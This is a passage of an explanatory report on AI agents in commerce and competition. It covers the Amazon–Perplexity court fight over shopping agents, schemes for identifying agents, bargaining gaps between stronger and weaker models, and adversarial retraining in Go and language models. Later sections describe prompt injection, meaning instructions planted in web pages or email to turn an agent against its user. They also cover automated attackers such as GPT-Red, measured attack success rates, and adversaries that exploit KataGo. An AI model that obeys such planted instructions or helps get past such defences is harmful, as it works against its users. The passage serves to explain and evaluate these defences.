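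The main question in court was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Perplexity argued that its servers never contacted Amazon's, because every page went to the user's computer first. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which a court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

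In March 2026 the trial judge, who had indicated at a hearing that the case was close, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of the store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

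On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or a company, and that the assistant is only a tool. On the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but that alone is not access. The Power Ventures case did not settle the question because the court there assumed access without discussing it.

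Smith also worried that if Perplexity's access counted as hacking, ordinary users might be guilty of helping. The hacking law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in favour of the accused.

The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a civil wrong, and whether new facts could show that it controls the assistant closely enough to count as entering. It also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

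Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling was limited to the evidence at the time, so proof of this accusation could reopen the question of access.

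### From hacking law to customer contracts

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, the evening before. Muse could shop on Amazon for its users, and Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the stores it could use. Users now saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed."

Amazon, which blocked Meta's Muse, complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon could not use robots.txt to block Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list. Amazon evidently recognised it another way.

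Recognizing agents takes work. In the Perplexity case, the trial judge found that Amazon had spent far more than $5,000 responding to Comet, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block it. Amazon can afford this, but a small shop facing dozens of undeclared agents might not be able to.

The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, which fits the court's view that the customer is the one entering the site. But a shop that closes a customer's account loses that customer's sales, so it has good reason to block only the agent. To win damages from the agent's maker, the shop would probably have to show more than a customer's breach, for example that the maker had accepted the terms itself or had induced customers to break them.

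### Platforms that invite agents in

Many trading platforms officially allow software to trade. Robinhood offers its customers trading agents, and Polymarket publishes an interface for trading programs and limits how fast they can send orders. Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, issues its account holders digital keys that let their programs trade.

US brokers must verify who opens an account. If an agent trades through that account, the broker can restrict the owner regardless of which model chose the trades. Each owner counts as one customer, no matter how many agents they run through the account or how many other customers use the same model. Polymarket's public trading records identify traders only by cryptocurrency wallet, which is weaker identification because one person can have several wallets.

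These platforms also have more to gain from agents, because an exchange that charges for each trade earns more when agents trade often. A shop that sells advertising may earn less when software browses in place of people. Still, Amazon has not ruled out working with outside agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners, according to PPC Land.

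### Identifying an agent and its owner

Anyone can write anything in a user-agent string, so a platform that relies on it has to trust the sender. Several proposals would use digital signatures to verify the sender instead. In the simplest version, the company that operates an agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. A website uses the public key to check that the request came from that company. This prevents others from impersonating a well-known agent, but it does not show which customer sent the agent or whether the agent is safe.

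In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company running the system could issue the identifier, but a platform would still need a reason to believe the attached information. A signature proves only who made a statement, so the reliability of a safety certificate depends on the organisation that did the testing.

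In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed linking agents to their owners by extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Ann lets an agent spend up to $200 on groceries this week. The shop would receive three signed records, which identify Ann, describe the agent and state what she has allowed it to do. The shop could refuse a $300 order, and if the agent caused trouble, it could restrict Ann without blocking everyone who uses the same model.

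The same link could expose Ann to more surveillance. If she used one identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of what she buys, and a restriction by one bookmaker could follow her to all the others, even if that bookmaker had misjudged her.

In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues described personhood credentials, a more private alternative. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one, and each website sees a different pseudonym. A bookmaker could recognise a restricted customer who came back, but could not use the pseudonym to find that customer in a rival's records. If agents had to carry their owner's pseudonym, the bookmaker could also apply a single betting limit across all of a customer's agents.

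This would still exclude people who cannot get a credential or do not trust the issuer. Requiring signatures and safety certificates could also exclude small developers if platforms accept only agents from a few large companies. Such exclusion seems easier to justify for an agent that spends money or opens private accounts than for one that reads a public price list.

### Protection from abuse or from comparison shopping

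Amazon has reasons unrelated to prices for excluding agents. An agent in a customer's account can see private information and spend money, and Comet sends screenshots to another company's servers. If something goes wrong, the customer may blame Amazon. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

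But Amazon offered the court little evidence of harm. Its evidence of lost customers or goodwill, which Smith called weak, rested on statements that the assistant "may not select the best price," delivery method or product. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity claimed that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce them.

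Perplexity offers a different explanation. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes its argument that customers can ask Comet to compare options, while Amazon is more interested in "serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions." Perplexity has an interest in this account, but the conflict it describes is real. For example, a customer might normally click on a sponsored $30 kettle, earning Amazon a $4.50 commission and a $1 advertising fee. If an agent ignores the advertisement and buys an equally good kettle for $24, the commission is $3.60. The customer saves $6 and Amazon loses $1.90, although nobody has cheated. An agent that can do this every week gives the customer something much like an edge.

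Some of Amazon's own conduct fits this explanation. According to Constantin, Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages. That may make recommendations worse for customers, but it also weakens Amazon's influence over what they buy. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested a "Buy For Me" feature that buys from other companies' websites. It also tells website owners that Amzn-User, a program that fetches live information for Alexa users, might not follow every robots.txt instruction because a user can initiate its actions. This resembles Perplexity's argument that its assistant acts for the user, although Amzn-User has a published name and Amazon describes it as fetching information, not shopping.

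None of this proves that Amazon excludes agents to protect its profits, and it could easily be motivated by both profit and security. The risk to private accounts justifies asking agents to identify themselves and handle passwords safely, but not excluding agents that do both. Amazon's rules for sellers let it exclude such agents without giving a reason. Its motives would be clearer from how it treats an agent that meets every security requirement but skips the advertisements to find the cheapest kettle.

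## Bargaining between stronger and weaker AI agents

When a price is negotiable, as it is for used goods and many supply contracts, it depends partly on how well each side's agent bargains. When the price is fixed, as it is for a kettle on Amazon, the item costs the same whichever agent buys it.

### How a gap in ability becomes a gap in price

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept as little as $40 for it, and a buyer would pay as much as $80. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and their combined gain is $40 whatever the price. At $60 they gain $20 each. At $70 the seller gains $30, or 75% of the total, and the buyer gains $10.

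A seller's agent that negotiates a price of $70 instead of $60 moves $10 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. If it can do this repeatedly, it has an edge. The buyer's loss is harder to see than a bookmaker's, because a buyer who values the item at $80 still gains $10 from the trade and is worse off only than they would have been with a better agent.

Bad bargaining can also destroy the $40 gain, because neither side gets any of it if the agents fail to agree. If the buyer's agent accepts a price of $85, the buyer ends up worse off than without the bicycle.

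In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best. When a mutually profitable price existed and the agents agreed on one, o3 took an average of 77.0% of the gain from trade as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. Sellers named the first price, which probably helped them. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then lowered its price until the buyer accepted.

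o3 took 88.4% of the gain against buyers using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against buyers that also used o3. In the bicycle example, those shares correspond to prices of $75.36 and $67.08, so the weaker agent would cost its owner about $8.

Although o3 bargained hard, it had the highest average rate of agreement both as a buyer and as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals and got only 24.3% of the gain. In a third of the negotiations, no price was profitable for both sides, so the right choice was to walk away. In 11.5% of these cases, o3 buyers still got sellers using GPT-4.1 to accept a loss.

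*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents with information about the other side's preferences described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the result.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week test in which AI agents traded real belongings for real money on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

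Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know that the versions used different models. Anthropic honoured the deals from one of the all-Opus versions, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

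Anthropic assigned the models at random and the same people took part in every version, so it could compare prices for the same item. Sellers got $2.68 more on average with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. If the two models were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. In one case, a broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

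The average participant took part in 5.4 of the deals that Anthropic honoured. At roughly $2.60 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost that person about $14. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku when the market contained both.

Anthropic also found that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $2.45 estimate is a better guide to what a weaker agent costs a buyer than this $5.55 difference, because the two averages cover different items. Anthropic acknowledges that even $2.45 could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

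Participants then rated the results of all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the participants who ranked their results, 28 had been represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

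Some participants may still have noticed the difference. A 17–11 split is consistent with chance, but a group of 28 is too small to rule out a real preference. If 61% of people truly preferred the Opus result, a split of that size would need a sample of about 84 to be statistically significant. Complaints in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average fairness score. Participants ranked everything they had bought and sold, so getting an item they really wanted may have mattered more than a few dollars. Still, a loss of about an eighth of the price caused no clear dissatisfaction, even when people could compare the results side by side.

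The participants were volunteers trading small sums with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. All the agents came from one company, and a week was too short for participants to learn from bad deals or change agents. A professional seller might exploit a weak agent more aggressively, but people would probably check prices more carefully when buying a car than when buying ping-pong balls.

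### Whether stronger agents enlarge the total gain

Once a buyer and seller have agreed to trade a particular bicycle, better bargaining only changes how they split the gain. Agents can increase the total gain by completing more worthwhile deals, finding a buyer who values the item more, or agreeing on better terms.

Project Deal provides little evidence that Opus increased the total number of deals in a market. Of the 782 deals made across the four versions, 186 came from the all-Opus version that Anthropic honoured, while the other three versions averaged 199 each. The extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may simply be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

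Better information about the owners might have helped more. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. The model again affected negotiating results more than the owner's instructions did, but the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly picked which of two books its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, adds that some cooperative agents accepted less desirable books so that everyone would get one.

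Supply contracts leave more room to increase the combined gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated a factory that makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop that sells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the factory doesn't. They negotiate both the number of units and the total payment. The number of units determines their combined profit, which the payment only divides between them. When demand averages 80 units, an order of 80 produces an expected combined profit of about $2,160, compared with about $1,795 for an order of 60.

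Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a benchmark of two fully rational negotiators who each draw the right conclusions from the other's offers. Those negotiators would capture practically all of the possible profit. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the strongest group captured 98.9% of that profit, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. In the weakest group, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side, while none did in the strongest group.

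The strongest models also took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest and 1.25 for the rational benchmark. When Liang and Xu made each extra round cost a party between 10% and 60% of its remaining profit, the strongest and weakest groups did equally well. AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so delay would rarely cost this much unless a person had to approve every offer.

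Stronger models could also take more of the profit. The table shows the buyer's share when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini negotiated.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Pairs with one strong and one weaker model captured 96.8% of the possible profit, and pairs of identical models captured 96.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Upgrading one side changed how the two sides split the profit but did not measurably change the total.

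Ability predicted the split less well when the models came from different companies. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargaining with each other captured 98.7% of the possible profit, but as a seller against the best models from OpenAI and Google, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3%. This shows that a model can be good at creating profit without being good at keeping it. It does not show that a much weaker model can outbargain a stronger one, because these were all top models.

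### Training a seller to find the best buyer

An agent that can choose among several buyers may both increase the gain from trade and take more of it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to sell products to three buyers in separate conversations. The model could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. The training rewarded it for selling as far above cost as possible, up to the list price.

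In one example, the product cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The three buyers could pay up to $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The seller asked each of them for the full list price, saw which one raised its bid, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. The sale created a gain of $19.62, of which the seller took $13.75. Selling to the buyer whose limit was $25.83 would have created a gain of only $7.08.

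Liu and colleagues then tested the seller on new products, first with three buyers and then with five.

| Test | Seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of the list-price margin earned per deal | Deals made with the highest-budget buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Trained seller | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Three buyers | GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Five buyers | Trained seller | 70.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
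| Five buyers | GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 46.5% |

With three buyers, the trained seller made more deals and usually sold to whoever valued the product most, so it increased the total gain as well as its own share.

With five buyers, using the trained seller instead of GPT-5.1 probably reduced the combined gains of buyer and seller. Liu and colleagues drew the buyers' budgets at random, with equal probability, from 40% to 115% of the list price, so the highest budget exceeded the second-highest by an average of only 12.5 percentage points. Finding the best buyer was therefore worth much less than making a sale at all, and GPT-5.1 made about a third more sales. The trained seller still earned more, averaging 54% of the list-price margin per negotiation, compared with 40% for GPT-5.1.

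The buyers could not learn from bad deals, see one another's offers or go to a rival seller. A real buyer who could do any of these things would be harder to exploit.

### What might make the losing side adapt

Comparison prices help a weaker agent only if they are close to what the other side would accept. In the tournament that o3 won, every agent could look up a product's highest and lowest past prices, yet large gaps between the models remained. The lowest price the seller would accept was always 10% to 40% below the lowest past price. If the lowest past price was $100 and the seller would have accepted $75, a buyer who refused to pay more than $100 could still overpay by up to $25.

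Giving agents more information about each other can reduce their combined gain. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compares agents that had only coarse information about other agents' preferences, values and costs with agents that had full information. In a trading game, full information raised the combined gain of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0% of the maximum, but lowered that of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8%. In auctions, it lowered the combined gain of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6% to 64.1%. Because these figures measure only the combined gain, they do not show whether weaker agents got a larger share.

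People seem to learn from repeated bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced buyers and sellers got better terms, though this may be partly because poor bargainers gave up. AI agents may not learn as readily. In the markets with hidden quality described earlier, AI buyers often went back to sellers who had cheated them. A reputation for hard bargaining is also harder to establish than one for poor quality, because buyers notice a failed repair more easily than an extra $5 on the price.

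The side that upgrades to a better agent first benefits most. When both sides in the supply negotiation use GPT-5-mini, the buyer gets 41.9% of the profit. If the buyer upgrades to GPT-5.2 first, its share rises to 52.3%. If the seller upgrades first, the buyer's share falls to 35.2%, and upgrading in response raises it only to 37.9%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. As in the race for speed, each side has a reason to pay for an upgrade, but after both upgrade, the buyer is worse off than before.

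Changing an agent's instructions would be cheaper than using a stronger model, but in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. According to 凤凰网, tough agents did slightly better in the book market.

More specific instructions had a larger effect in the supply negotiations. Liang and Xu told the agents how much delay would cost each side. When two GPT-5 models negotiated, the buyer's share was about 67% if delay cost the seller more and about 26% if it cost the buyer more. A company could therefore tell its agent to act as if it had plenty of time, but a real opponent might not believe it. In the experiment, both agents knew each side's costs.

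### Why an unnoticed loss can continue

All of these remedies require someone to suspect a problem. A bookmaker can see from its accounts when a customer keeps winning, and a market maker soon sees the price move against it. But if the broken bicycle was worth $20 to its owner and sold for $38, the owner sees an $18 profit and has no record showing that a better agent could have got $27 more.

Checking each deal for a loss would catch the worst mistakes, such as the money-losing supply contracts, but not a profitable deal at a poor price. Detecting poor prices takes many comparable deals. Suppose a buyer overpays by an average of $2.50, and prices for similar items have a standard deviation of $10. By the formula used earlier for bettors, the overpayment would be two standard errors above zero after (2 × 10/2.5)² = 64 purchases. A buyer making five purchases a week would need about three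 months, even if they knew the usual price of everything they bought.

A large company could find out much faster than an individual or small business whether its AI agent is getting worse deals than a stronger model would, by randomly assigning different models to similar negotiations, as Anthropic did. An edge from better bargaining is therefore likely to last longer against individuals and small businesses.

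Competition could still shrink such an edge if other sellers offered the same careless buyer slightly lower prices. But rivals cannot easily see prices agreed in private conversations, especially for one-off items such as used goods. The weak agent's developers could also shrink the edge by retraining the agent on its bad deals, but they could not identify those deals from a list of sales that all made a profit.

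## Attack and defence between AI agents that retrain

The bargaining agents in these experiments did not change, no matter how often they overpaid. Developers can retrain an agent that keeps making the same mistake, and it will usually stop. But the other side can then train an agent to look for a new mistake. Game theory offers a way to tell whether the retrained agent is harder to beat overall or just loses to different opponents.

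### Best responses and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, for an average gain of

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round.

Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this player.

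A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can expect to win against it. The value of the game is the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, so this player's exploitability equals the opponent's expected gain, 0.25.

A player's past results can hide this weakness. The same player breaks even against someone who always plays rock and would see no reason to change until an opponent tried paper.

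### Why retraining can go in circles

Suppose the player retrains after losing to paper. The best response is to play scissors every time, so the player wins every round until the opponent retrains and switches to rock. The player then moves to paper, the opponent to scissors, the player to rock, and the opponent back to paper, where it started.

Each change looks like a great success to whoever makes it, because it turns steady losses into steady wins. But the retrained player now always makes the same move, which gives it an exploitability of 1, four times what it was before. There is just as much to win after every round of retraining, unlike in price competition, where each new trader leaves less profit for the next.

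The player can escape the cycle by choosing moves at random, each a third of the time. No opponent can then gain anything on average, so exploitability is zero. But this player also gains nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock.

A learning program can look for such a mixture by keeping its old opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method that builds a population of strategies for each side. In each round, it trains a best response to a mixture of the other side's strategies and adds that response to the population. Retraining against only the latest opponent is the special case in which that opponent is the whole mixture.

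If the population starts with rock, the best response is paper, and the best response to paper is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the safest mixture is a third of each, and no new strategy can beat it. In a complicated game, though, the population contains only the strategies that training has found so far, and someone may still find one that beats the mixture.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

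The most detailed evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, a free Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program usually searches possible continuations before each move. When it examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

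In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries trained only on their own moves, so they learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but they could query it for the move it would play in any position.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

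When the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, the adversary found a different weakness. KataGo badly misjudged large groups of its own stones that formed a ring, and often predicted the loss of one only a move before it happened. The new adversary beat the original KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training took by the researchers' estimate and 10% by a later one.

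The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they play Go so poorly that amateurs can beat them. People can also copy the adversaries' method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

### Three attempts to defend the program

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions that contained the ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

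In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one of the alternatives, they trained the defender and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, the type KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbouring areas, and one theory was that this made a large ring hard to evaluate. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

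They tested each defence by training new adversaries against it. The table shows how often adversaries that exploited ring-shaped groups won.

| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's wins with more search | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo with extra positions, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
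| KataGo with extra positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo with extra positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure is high because the researchers trained the vision transformer for only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary's total includes the work on the original adversary. Even so, the result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness.

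The training shares also overstate the compute needed to defeat an updated defence. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. Training that earlier adversary had already taken 3,378 GPU-days, and adapting it took only 293 more, or about 0.7% of KataGo's total. Someone who already has a winning method may therefore be able to adapt it with little extra compute.

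Learning to resist a known adversary took even less computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries used 18 times as much as training the defender.

Another adversary exploited a new weakness that did not involve a ring, getting the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. After 6% as much training as KataGo, it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did less well when KataGo searched more.

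### Fixing one weakness or lowering exploitability

The experiments show that retraining can fix a known weakness. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time when it examined 256 positions per move. It also generally beat the earlier adversaries. The defender was still learning from games from every earlier round, so old methods did not start working again the way they do in rock-paper-scissors. But the adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring that the defender failed to recognise, even though they looked much the same to a human.

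There is much less evidence that retraining lowered exploitability in general. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best response to KataGo. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. An adversary that wins 97% of games gains an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, so the exploitability of undefended KataGo is at least 0.94 when it searches 4,096 positions per move. After nine rounds of retraining, the final adversary won 59% of games, an average gain of 0.18.

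But the original, undefended KataGo was a stronger opponent than that adversary. It beat the retrained version in 66% of games when both examined 4,096 positions per move, so the retrained version's exploitability was at least 0.32. Retraining had evidently made the program worse at ordinary Go.

The known minimum therefore fell from 0.94 to 0.32, but the true figure may have changed very little, because a perfect player would probably beat either version almost every time. A more practical measure of robustness, which Tseng and colleagues also used, is how hard it is to find an opponent that wins.

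By that measure, the nine rounds helped only when the program searched many positions per move. The researchers trained a fresh adversary that had never faced the earlier defenders. With 5% of the compute used to train the final defender, it won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. At 256 positions, it was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo.

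The attackers had one important advantage in these tests, which was that they could practise as long as needed against a program that did not change. A trader looking for weaknesses in a real counterparty usually has to risk money on each attempt, and the counterparty may retrain in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps updating while an adversary is learning to beat it.

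In other ways, Go should be easier to defend than a market. The rules never change, each player has a limited choice of moves, and it is always clear who won.

### Training against many opponents

Both groups of Go researchers suggested training against a population of opponents as a next step. Czempin and Gleave had already tried this in two much simpler games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). In one, two agents move around a grid and score points by tagging each other with a beam of light. Agents that had learned by playing against themselves for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average.

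Training against 20 to 80 opponents made the agents harder to beat. Adversaries generally needed more training as the number of opponents grew, though the results varied a lot between runs. In the second game, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Training against n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computing as self-play, so training against 80 takes 81 times as much.

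More recent work has found the same problem outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut a known attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different main weakness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simple retraining gave poor protection in the video game StarCraft II. A more elaborate defence failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

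OpenAI has since used a population of models on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material such as a web page or email to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. GPT-Red trained against many defending models that were learning at the same time. The training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

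In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. The researchers also tested saved versions of an attacker against earlier and later versions of its defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defender versions, which suggests that the attacker was improving and not just cycling through the same strategies.

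OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test on scenarios that neither model had trained on, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. Its success rate had fallen with each new model since GPT-5.3. This is better evidence of general improvement than a test on old attacks, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on GPT-5.6.

This is still an easier test than the one KataGo failed, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, whereas the Go researchers trained new adversaries against the defended program itself. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved."

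A newer model can be easier to attack than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured attack success rates of 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the minor update that followed.

Limiting what an agent can do may work better than teaching it to recognise attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against an attacker that adapts to the defence in place. Developers can retrain a detector on the attacks it missed, but the attacker can then search for new ones that get past the retrained detector. The strongest defences in the tests restricted where an agent could get the details of its actions. For example, a payment agent might accept account numbers only from its owner, so a false number in an email would have no effect even if the agent failed to recognise the attack.

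### Repairing software and changing a strategy

Software developers also fix exploitable flaws, but a patch can often remove a flaw without changing much else. For example, if a program fails to check the length of a file name, a developer can add the check, and everyone who installs the update is protected.

Changing a strategy is different because doing one thing less means doing something else more. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player cuts rock from half the time to a quarter and raises paper to half. An opponent who always plays paper no longer wins on average, but one who always plays scissors now gains 0.25 per round, so fixing the known weakness has left the player exactly as exploitable as before.

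The difference between patching software and changing a strategy is not absolute. A patch can break something else, so *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking both that the flaw is gone and that the program still works as intended. Some changes to a strategy also work much like a patch. The rule against early passing stopped KataGo's first adversary completely, and the next adversary never won that way. The repaired program was only slightly weaker, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

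Ben Asher and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the web browser Firefox. The model found 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. The search took two weeks in January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours of hearing from Anthropic. The update containing them came out on 24 February, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Users therefore waited about three and a half to eight weeks for a repair, depending on when in January the model found each flaw.

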